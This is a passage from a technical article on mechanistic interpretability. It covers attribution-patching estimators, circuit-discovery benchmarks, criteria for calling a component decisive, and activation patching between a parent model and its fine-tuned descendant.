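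The correction can increase the error when the patch is large. In Pythia-410M on the same task, a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. On factual recall, no correction helped much. In Pythia-410M, the error was 68.7% without correction, 64.4% with five steps and 63.9% with integrated gradients for each head. Both refined methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so it is odd that their errors are still this high and nearly the same. Either both need many more steps here, or the exact measurement differs from the gradient estimates for some reason other than curvature.

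### What AtP\* repairs

Kramár and colleagues focused mainly on false negatives, which are components that matter but get estimates near zero. Their improved version of attribution patching, AtP\*, addresses two causes of these errors.

The first correction deals with saturated attention. When the researcher patches a query or key, AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly, then multiplies the change in the weights by the metric's gradient with respect to them. It uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes. On a factual task in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention.

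The second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose patching a head has a direct effect of 2 logits and an indirect effect of −1.9 through a later layer, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient exaggerates the indirect effect by 5%, that part comes out at −1.995 and the estimated total is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and combines the absolute values:

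$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{e}_\ell\big|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{e}_\ell$ the estimate without layer $\ell$. In a 12-layer model, the head in the example gets 2 without the compensating layer, 0 without its own layer, and 0.005 in the ten other cases. Its score is 2.05/11, or about 0.19. That makes it visible in a ranking, but 0.19 isn't an accurate measure of an effect of 0.1, and the absolute values discard the sign. GradDrop also needs a backward pass for each layer.

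### Edges, EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between components. EAP scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input. GPT-2 small has about 30,000 edges, and EAP scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over several points. *MIB* tests two versions, each with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs interpolates the token embeddings from one prompt to the other, so its compute grows only with the number of steps. EAP-IG-activations interpolates the activations layer by layer, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. Changing the embeddings changes every component's output, so even with infinitely many steps, EAP-IG-inputs may not converge to the effect of patching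 one edge in a model run on a single prompt.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also offers EAP-GP, which replaces EAP-IG's straight path with one chosen to avoid regions where the gradient has saturated. EAP-GP takes about twice as much compute.

### CEAP and the order of scores

Equal steps in the embeddings can produce unequal steps in a component's output. Suppose the activation $a$ in the saturation example takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 over three equal steps in the embeddings. The gradients of $\min(a,1)$ at the start of each step are 1, 1 and 0. Integrated gradients multiplies their average, 2/3, by the total change in activation, 3, and gives an estimate of 2, although the true effect is 1. The estimate is too high because the last step, where the gradient is 0, covers two thirds of the activation's change but gets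 only a third of the weight.

Wu and colleagues correct the weights in conductance-based EAP (CEAP). With $a^k$ for the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps, the two scores are

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Conductance multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. In the example, this gives 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.

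Wu and colleagues justify the change with a property they call additive order preservation, which applies when the metric is a sum of separate branches, each depending on its own activation. A score has this property if ranking the branches by absolute score puts them in the same order as ranking them by how much patching each one changes the metric. Conductance has it because integrating a branch's gradient along the path its activation actually takes gives the change in that branch, which equals the effect of patching it.

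Integrated gradients don't have the property, and a counterexample with two branches proves it. The input rises from 0 to 3. The first branch depends on an activation that rises unevenly:

| Input | Rise in the activation | Slope of the metric | Change in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whole path | 5/3 | 2/3 on average | 2/3 |

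The second branch's activation rises steadily by 3 with a slope of 1/3, so it changes the metric by 1 and matters more. Integrated gradients give it a score of 1, but give the first branch 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. The order is reversed. (Wu and colleagues print scores of 3 and 10/3, having dropped a factor of 1/3 from both, which doesn't affect the order.)

The theorem covers sums of separate branches, but in a transformer later layers mix the branches. CEAP selected edges more consistently across samples of prompts, but its circuits weren't always more faithful than those of EAP-IG. In GPT-2 XL it did better on nearly all templates for subject-verb agreement, while the results on two other tasks were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains in faithfulness are inconsistent because a faithfulness test patches all the excluded edges at once, which puts the model on a different path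 from the one used for scoring.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates methods by the circuits they produce. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method scores the edges or components of a model, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. CPR averages faithfulness over these sizes (higher is better), and CMD averages its distance from 1 (lower is better). The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the score is the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

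| Method | CMD: indirect objects, GPT-2 | CMD: indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: colours, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: easy science, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
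| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

According to *MIB*, EAP-IG-inputs does best on average on both metrics, with EAP and EAP-IG-activations close behind. But these rankings don't measure how accurately each method estimates individual effects. Exact patching has no approximation error, yet it did much worse than EAP on Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests this is because exact patching was so slow that it had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Whole components score poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of a head's outgoing edges towards size when the head is included.

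Zhang and Wang found the same mismatch with an interaction-aware backpropagation method designed to produce faithful circuits. It estimated the effects of single heads significantly less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

A method's CPR and CMD can come from different circuits built from the same scores. For Gemma-2 on indirect objects, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single set of circuits could have both, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies an average distance of at least 2.20 from 1. The circuits behind the CPR of 3.20 also greatly exaggerate the behaviour.

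Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* covers eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. This raised the CPR for GPT-2 on indirect objects from 1.85 with EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43. Another team dropped edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data and kept a fixed share of positive edges. Its method matched or slightly improved the best CMD on several tasks, but did worse than plain EAP on the colour questions with Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

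*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used Llama 3.1 to test a variant that replaces ordinary gradients with modified propagation rules. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Its CMD averaged 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

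Plain EAP may also become less reliable in deeper models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found it erratic on the larger Pythia models. EAP-IG was steadier, but needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach comparable faithfulness. ACDC is a slower search that tests edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the metric by more than a set tolerance.

### Screening, then exact patching

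The safest use of these estimates is to choose components for exact patching. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect size and work down the list with exact patching, which removes false positives. To check for false negatives, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to bound the chance that a large effect remains among them. Nanda also considers false negatives the more serious error in screening, since researchers never go back to a component the screen missed.

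Zhang and Wang's curvature term can help choose which estimates to check. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag components where the ratio is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates that a researcher doesn't check. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the estimates' errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They patched a representative sample of neurons exactly, shifted the estimates for unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error, and used the remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error was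 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction adds little if the aim is a shortlist.

The sample has to be representative. Correcting with the median error of only the largest estimates raised the error in eight of nine settings. Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting each head's average effect with errors measured on earlier prompts. This lowered the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5 on the indirect object task.

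Uncorrected estimates are a poor basis for comparing training runs because they add sampling variance and because training can change their error as well as the true effect. In the saturation example, suppose fine-tuning raises the clean activation from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else. The true effect is 1 in both models, but the estimate from the corrupted prompt rises from 1 to 3. A researcher who screens two models should therefore combine the shortlists and use exact patching to measure every component on the combined list in both models.

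## When a component counts as decisive

Even exact effects for every component leave open which ones to call decisive. Researchers use this word, and others such as "key" and "responsible", for at least four claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Corrupting the component in the clean forward pass removes the behaviour |
| Sufficient | Restoring the component in the corrupted forward pass brings the behaviour back |
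| Largest in effect | No other component changes the behaviour metric as much |
| Specific | The same intervention does little to other behaviours, and intervening on similar components does little to this one |

A component can count as decisive by one test but not by another. In the indirect object task, the name movers have the largest direct effects, yet removing them barely hurts GPT-2 small's performance, because later heads compensate.

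### What denoising and noising show

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two tests can give different results. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component C determines the answer from their outputs. C could be an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both A and B do, or an OR gate, which needs only one of them to output 1.

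| Forward pass | A | B | C in the AND gate | C in the OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, noising A removes the behaviour, but denoising A does nothing because B is still corrupted. In the OR gate, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A does nothing because B is still intact. The same holds for B. A researcher will therefore find C with either method, but will miss both inputs of an AND gate by only denoising and both inputs of an OR gate by only noising.

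Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER gate, where C is the sum of its inputs and both methods find A and B. They point out that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so tend to miss parts of OR gates. To fix this, they find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare them. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the denoising circuit to OR gates, and those in both to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, because one with a higher threshold will drop some weaker ADDER connections, which then look like parts of an AND or OR gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all needed.

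Depth also affects what denoising finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron, since breaking any of them breaks the completion. Among these, denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone is enough because its clean output already reflects what the earlier components did on the clean prompt.

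Denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together carry all the relevant information at some depth. The whole residual stream at any layer is also a cross-section, so patching it always recovers the entire gap. A component that passes the denoising test may be the last step of a long computation, and the test gives no information about the earlier steps.

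A component is also sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts have in common. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The components that identify that the answer should be a country are already active in both forward passes.

### Dividing credit among redundant components

If neither A nor B is necessary alone, a researcher can ablate them together. The interaction between them is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

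$$I_{AB} = e_{AB} - e_A - e_B$$

An effect is 1 if noising removes the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Noising either input to an OR gate alone has an effect of 0, but noising both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For an AND gate, noising either input or both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Denoising reverses the signs.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives an example similar to the OR gate. A model with 51 million parameters learned to read a code word in a story and repeat it when asked. Xu chose four heads in the first layer whose outputs had become much more varied just as the model learned the task. Xu then set these heads to zero, first one at a time and then together. The model's accuracy was 84.3% with all heads intact.

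| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |

The separate drops add up to 36.6 points, about half of the joint drop, which suggests that the heads partly compensate for one another. But some of the difference may come from the metric, because accuracy stays the same until a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. Four heads that each contribute a fixed number of logits could produce the same pattern.

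The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of language models trained for medicine, ablated attention heads and parts of MLP blocks separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The study interprets this as redundancy, but judging by the gates, that is probably wrong. Two components that can replace each other have a joint effect larger than the sum. One would expect a smaller joint effect from components that are both needed, such as two steps in a chain, because removing either one already causes most of the damage. The study also notes that this is a single, unreplicated measurement.

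Joint ablation measures a group's effect but doesn't divide it among the members. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this. Write $v(S)$ for the behaviour metric when the components in set $S$ have their clean outputs and the others have their corrupted ones. Starting with everything corrupted, the researcher restores the components one by one and credits each with the change it causes. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ components, this is

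$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the OR gate, whichever component comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. With two components, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

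The first bracket is the effect of denoising A and the second is the effect of noising it. The Shapley value is their average, so it is nonzero for both inputs of either gate. The values always add up to the total effect, so the method never counts a contribution twice.

However, the Shapley value also gives A and B 1/2 each in the AND gate. A researcher who sees only these values can't tell whether removing one component would destroy the behaviour or leave it intact.

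The computation is also long, because $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value, which takes only 8 readings. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit would need about 67 million. One shortcut is to keep only single effects and interactions between pairs, as *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does:

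$$\phi_i \approx \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\Delta_{ij}$$

This formula is exact for two components but can be badly wrong for three. If any one of three components is enough for the behaviour, each has a single effect of 1 and an interaction of −1 with each of the others, so the formula gives each component 1 − 1 = 0, while the true value is 1/3. The shortcut would therefore give no credit to the kind of redundant group that the Shapley value is meant to handle. The paper applies the formula to the entropy of attention patterns, so its scores don't measure effects on a behaviour.

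A head can be redundant with one head and synergistic with another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scored all 45 pairs among ten heads of the indirect object circuit by synergy minus redundancy. The most redundant pair was heads 5.5 and 3.0 (−0.226), which both signal that a name has been repeated. The most synergistic pair was head 5.5 and head 7.3 (0.193), which uses this signal. Head 5.5 is thus replaceable as a source of the signal, but it is also part of a chain in which both steps matter.

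### Complete and minimal circuits

Two properties of circuits correspond to these questions about single components. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the behaviour can depend on, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues test a circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. The two must still behave similarly, whichever heads are removed. Nobody can check every set of heads, so Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour disappears.

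Chen and colleagues show that a small circuit can't generally be both faithful and complete. In their toy example, $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output contains $A_1$, $A_2$ and either $A_3$ or $A_4$, since the OR gate needs only one input. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output contains $A_3$, $A_4$ and either $A_1$ or $A_2$, since losing one input breaks the AND gate.

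A search that removes connections one at a time will drop the first branch of an OR gate that it tests, because the second still works, and then keep the second because it has become necessary. The order of the search therefore determines which branch survives. When comparing training runs, a researcher may find a different branch in each model and wrongly conclude that training moved the behaviour, even though both models contain both branches.

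### Rules for choosing components

Researchers need a rule for deciding which components are important from their effects. Zhang and Nanda select heads whose effects are at least two standard deviations from the mean, which avoids judging by eye but is strict. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the rule selected 7 of the 13 main heads they were looking for in the indirect object circuit, and none of the duplicate token heads.

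Under this rule, whether a head counts as decisive also depends on the other heads' effects. Suppose 5 of 144 heads have an effect of 1 logit and the rest have none. The threshold is then about 0.40 logits, and the rule selects all five. If one of the other heads had an effect of 10 logits, the threshold would rise to 1.80 and the rule would no longer select the five. If a behaviour is spread equally over more than a fifth of the heads and the rest have no effect, the rule selects no heads. And if the effects are just normally distributed noise, about 5% of heads still qualify.

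Another common rule is to take the top $k$ components, which always returns $k$ however many matter. Xu's results on induction, the ability to predict B after a sequence such as "A B … A", show that this rule can include heads that matter little and miss heads that matter. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were and ablated the top six. Three were induction heads, and ablating any one of them alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Ablating any one of the other three lowered it by at most 1 point. In Pythia-410M, ablating the top six lowered accuracy by only 43%, while ablating all 11 heads with a strong induction pattern lowered it to zero.

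A third rule chooses the smallest circuit above some level of faithfulness, such as 90%. This leaves out redundant branches, as in the OR gate, and favours circuits without harmful components. Suppose helpful heads add 10 logits to the gap and harmful heads subtract 4, for a gap of 6. A circuit with 60% of the helpful contributions and none of the harmful ones also produces a gap of 6, so it is perfectly faithful on average while missing much of what the model does. The cutoff is also arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to examine how recovery changes with circuit size, since recovering 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

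### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace these cutoffs with statistical tests. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit should do better on 40% to 60% of prompts.
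- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from programs, where the true circuit is known. Two come from small transformers, one that performs induction and one that predicts variable names in Python documentation. The last two come from GPT-2 small, one for the indirect object task and one for completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

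| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Despite these failures, Shi and colleagues found that both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The minimality failures are more serious, because removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit, or about half from the later-year circuit, made little difference to faithfulness.

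Passing one of these tests can be weak evidence for a circuit. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass, while one that is always 0.001 too low would fail. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no evidence against it, which can happen because the tests are too weak to detect a real departure. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. In the minimality test, the comparison edges for the Python circuit had effects near zero, so even edges with tiny effects passed.

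In tests of whether circuits are necessary, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the same number of edges at random. But under token replacement, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This is possible because a model with every output replaced processes the corrupted prompt, whereas a model without its circuit combines parts of two prompts. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

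### Controls for specificity

A head may be necessary for a behaviour because the model needs it for almost everything, so one control is to measure the effect of the same ablation on an unrelated task. In the code-word experiment, Xu also measured the model's loss on ordinary text. Ablating the four selected heads raised the loss from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating four other heads from the same layer raised it about as much, to 1.80, but left code-word accuracy at 84.7%. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss to 3.96 but lowered code-word accuracy to 12.9%, only slightly below its level with the four selected heads ablated. These results are good evidence that the four heads mainly serve the code-word task.

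A researcher can also keep the model intact and remove the task from the prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) found in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that this changes what components with a causal role in the task contribute to the output, while other components contribute the same amount as before. A head whose contribution stays constant can still look important in direct logit attribution.

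The other main control is to ablate the same number of heads in each layer, chosen at random. Layers differ in how much they affect the output, so random heads from the whole model would be a less informative comparison. Xu used this control for induction in three larger models, on 2,000 sequences of random tokens.

| Model | Heads ablated | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the induction heads | Accuracy without random heads |
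|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, only removing the selected induction heads lowered accuracy, but both models could barely do the task even when intact. The figures for OLMo 1B correspond to 20 correct answers when intact, 1 without the selected heads and 44 without the random heads. In OLMoE, removing the random heads also eliminated most of the ability. Xu suggests this may be because the random heads' layers contain many other heads related to induction. The difference in OLMoE was clearer on ordinary text, where removing the selected heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

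Each control in the table is a single random draw. Xu considers this adequate when the effect is small, but results can vary widely between draws. For a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, the original random draw raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu couldn't find the cause. The eight draws for OLMo 1B were much steadier, between 0.75% and 1.95%. A single draw close to the intact model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether other draws would be close too. The paper also lists exactly the same three control accuracies for a different experiment, which ablated eight or nine heads per model, so Xu seems to have reused controls that can't match both sets. It would be better to draw many random sets and report how many do as much damage as the selected heads.

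### Two hard cases

The first MLP block of GPT-2 is a useful test for any definition of "decisive". Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL when they patched MLP blocks on factual prompts. They set these effects aside because the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. If effect size were the only criterion, this block would be decisive for recalling facts, identifying indirect objects and most other behaviours. It is better to call it necessary but not specific. Leaving it out of a circuit would be a mistake, because the circuit wouldn't work without it, but it doesn't help explain how one behaviour differs from another.

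Sometimes nearly every layer has a similar effect. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied how language models respond to features more common in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". They rewrote requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters with and without these features. They then patched activations between 1,034 pairs of prompts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs.

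| Layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.574 |
| 3 | 6.550 |
| 4 | 6.521 |
| 7 | 6.399 |
| 6 | 6.396 |
| 15 | 5.887 |
| 22 | 5.444 |

Van Koevering and Field conclude that the strongest causal contributions are in layers 0 to 7. The average effect does decline with depth, but layer 22 still has 83% of the effect of layer 0. Within the first eight layers, the means range only from about 6.4 to 6.6, while the standard deviation across prompt pairs is 3.4 to 3.7 for the top five layers. Layer 0 leads layer 3 by only 0.024, which is weak grounds for calling it the decisive layer.

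A flat profile may also come from the method, since patching the whole residual stream should have a similar effect at every depth. The KL divergence may include changes unrelated to formality or complexity. Patching from an unrelated request would show how much of the 6.5 is specific to the request's phrasing, and patching single heads or MLP blocks might separate the layers. Without such tests, layer 3 ranking first in another training run would not be evidence that the behaviour had moved.

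## Locating what a training run changed

A reliable ranking of a fine-tuned model's components shows where the model computes a behaviour. Training may have changed the weights elsewhere, and the best place to edit the model to remove the behaviour may differ from both.

Suppose a model has two components, an early MLP block and a later attention head. The MLP block writes a number into the residual stream. The head reads the number, multiplies it by 2 and adds the result to the logit difference. In the parent model the MLP block writes 1, so the logit difference is 2. Fine-tuning changes only the MLP block, which now writes 3, so the logit difference rises to 6.

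| Model | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Parent | 2 |
| Parent with the head's output from the fine-tuned model | 6 |
| Parent with the head's weights from the fine-tuned model | 2 |
| Parent with the MLP block's weights from the fine-tuned model | 6 |
| Fine-tuned model, with the head edited to multiply by 2/3 | 2 |

Training left the head's weights unchanged, so swapping them between the two models does nothing. Patching the head's output still carries over the whole change in behaviour, and editing the head removes the new behaviour completely.

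### Patching between models

Ordinary activation patching runs one model on two prompts. To patch between models, the researcher instead gives the same prompt to a parent and its fine-tuned descendant, then overwrites an activation in one with the activation from the same place in the other. Putting fine-tuned activations into the parent tests whether they are enough to produce the new behaviour there. Putting the parent's activations into the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace.

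If the patch covers the whole residual stream after layer $L$, at every token position, it has a simple interpretation. Write $F_{\le L}$ for the fine-tuned model's embedding and first $L$ layers, and $P_{>L}$ for everything after that in the parent. The patched output on a text $x$ is

$$P_{>L}\big(F_{\le L}(x)\big)$$

Patching the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the parent at layer $L$, at every token position, gives the same output as a hybrid model with the fine-tuned model's weights up to layer $L$ and the parent's weights after it. Patching at layer 12 therefore tests the weight changes in all of the first 12 layers together.

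The fraction of the gap between the models that the patch recovers must go from about 0 before the first layer to about 1 after the last, whatever training did. Before the first layer the hybrid is the parent, provided that training left the embedding unchanged. After the last layer it is the fine-tuned model, apart from any change to the final normalisation and the output matrix. The useful information is therefore in the change between layers. Suppose patching recovers 0.05 of the gap at layer 4, 0.80 at layer 8 and 0.90 at layer 12. Layer 12 has the highest score, but layers 9 to 12 add only 0.10, while layers 5 to 8 add 0.75. These increments also depend on the order in which layers are replaced, because each layer's new weights are tested with fine-tuned layers before them and parent layers after them.

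Patching only one head or token position isn't equivalent to swapping any set of weights. The patch copies the effects of upstream weight changes without copying the changed weights themselves, as patching the head's output did in the table.

### Preference training in a small Llama model

The most direct claim that training changes one place comes from Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*. Chaudhury patched between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which both have 16 layers. The test material was 80 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, each with one response that human annotators preferred ($y^+$) and one that they rejected ($y^-$). The metric was the margin between them:

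$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Replacing one layer's hidden states in the base model with those of the tuned model raised the margin, mainly in the middle layers and little in the early and late ones. At layer 9, Chaudhury also patched in a version of the activations that kept only their four main components. This raised the margin by 161.6 on average, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

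The weak effect of late layers is puzzling, because patching the whole residual stream at every position in the last layers should have carried over nearly all of the difference between the models. The effect could still peak in the middle layers if the hybrids there overshot the tuned model, or if the patch covered only part of the stream. In either case, the peak would not show that training mostly changed the middle layers.

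Chaudhury's second piece of evidence is a LASSO regression that uses the distance between the two models' activations at each layer to predict the gain from patching. LASSO sets the coefficients of less useful variables to zero, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient. However, distances at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, and LASSO tends to keep one correlated variable and drop the others, even if all of them matter. The coefficient is also negative (−0.18), which means the gain was smaller on examples where the models differed more at layer 8.

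The study covers one pair of small models. The tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning according to the text, but with direct preference optimisation, a different kind of training, according to a figure. The share of variance in the four components is about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table. The result is a reason to look at the middle layers in other models, but it doesn't establish that preference training is local.

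### Entity tracking after arithmetic training

Patching single groups of heads between models can show which step of a computation has improved. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B unexpectedly becomes better at remembering which object is in which box after fine-tuning on arithmetic. Their prompts describe seven boxes in sentences such as "The coin is in box F", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the".

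Path patching identified a circuit of 72 heads in the original Llama-7B. Some heads work out the position of the right object in the text and pass it on, and others, called value fetchers, use that position to retrieve the object. The same 72 heads were then tested in three fine-tuned descendants by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Ratio |
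|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero, so the original circuit clearly survived. But the high ratios don't show how much of the improvement lies outside that circuit. Arithmetic training raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by only 6 or 7. Prakash and colleagues also searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models and found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, as in Chhabra and colleagues' fine-tunes of GPT-2 small.

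To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched the outputs of groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same text. The value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. The outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. So the fine-tuned value fetchers produce a better representation of the object, and Llama-7B's later layers can use it without fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the value fetchers' own weights improved, because their outputs also reflect every change in earlier layers, including the better position signal.

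### Swapping weights instead of activations

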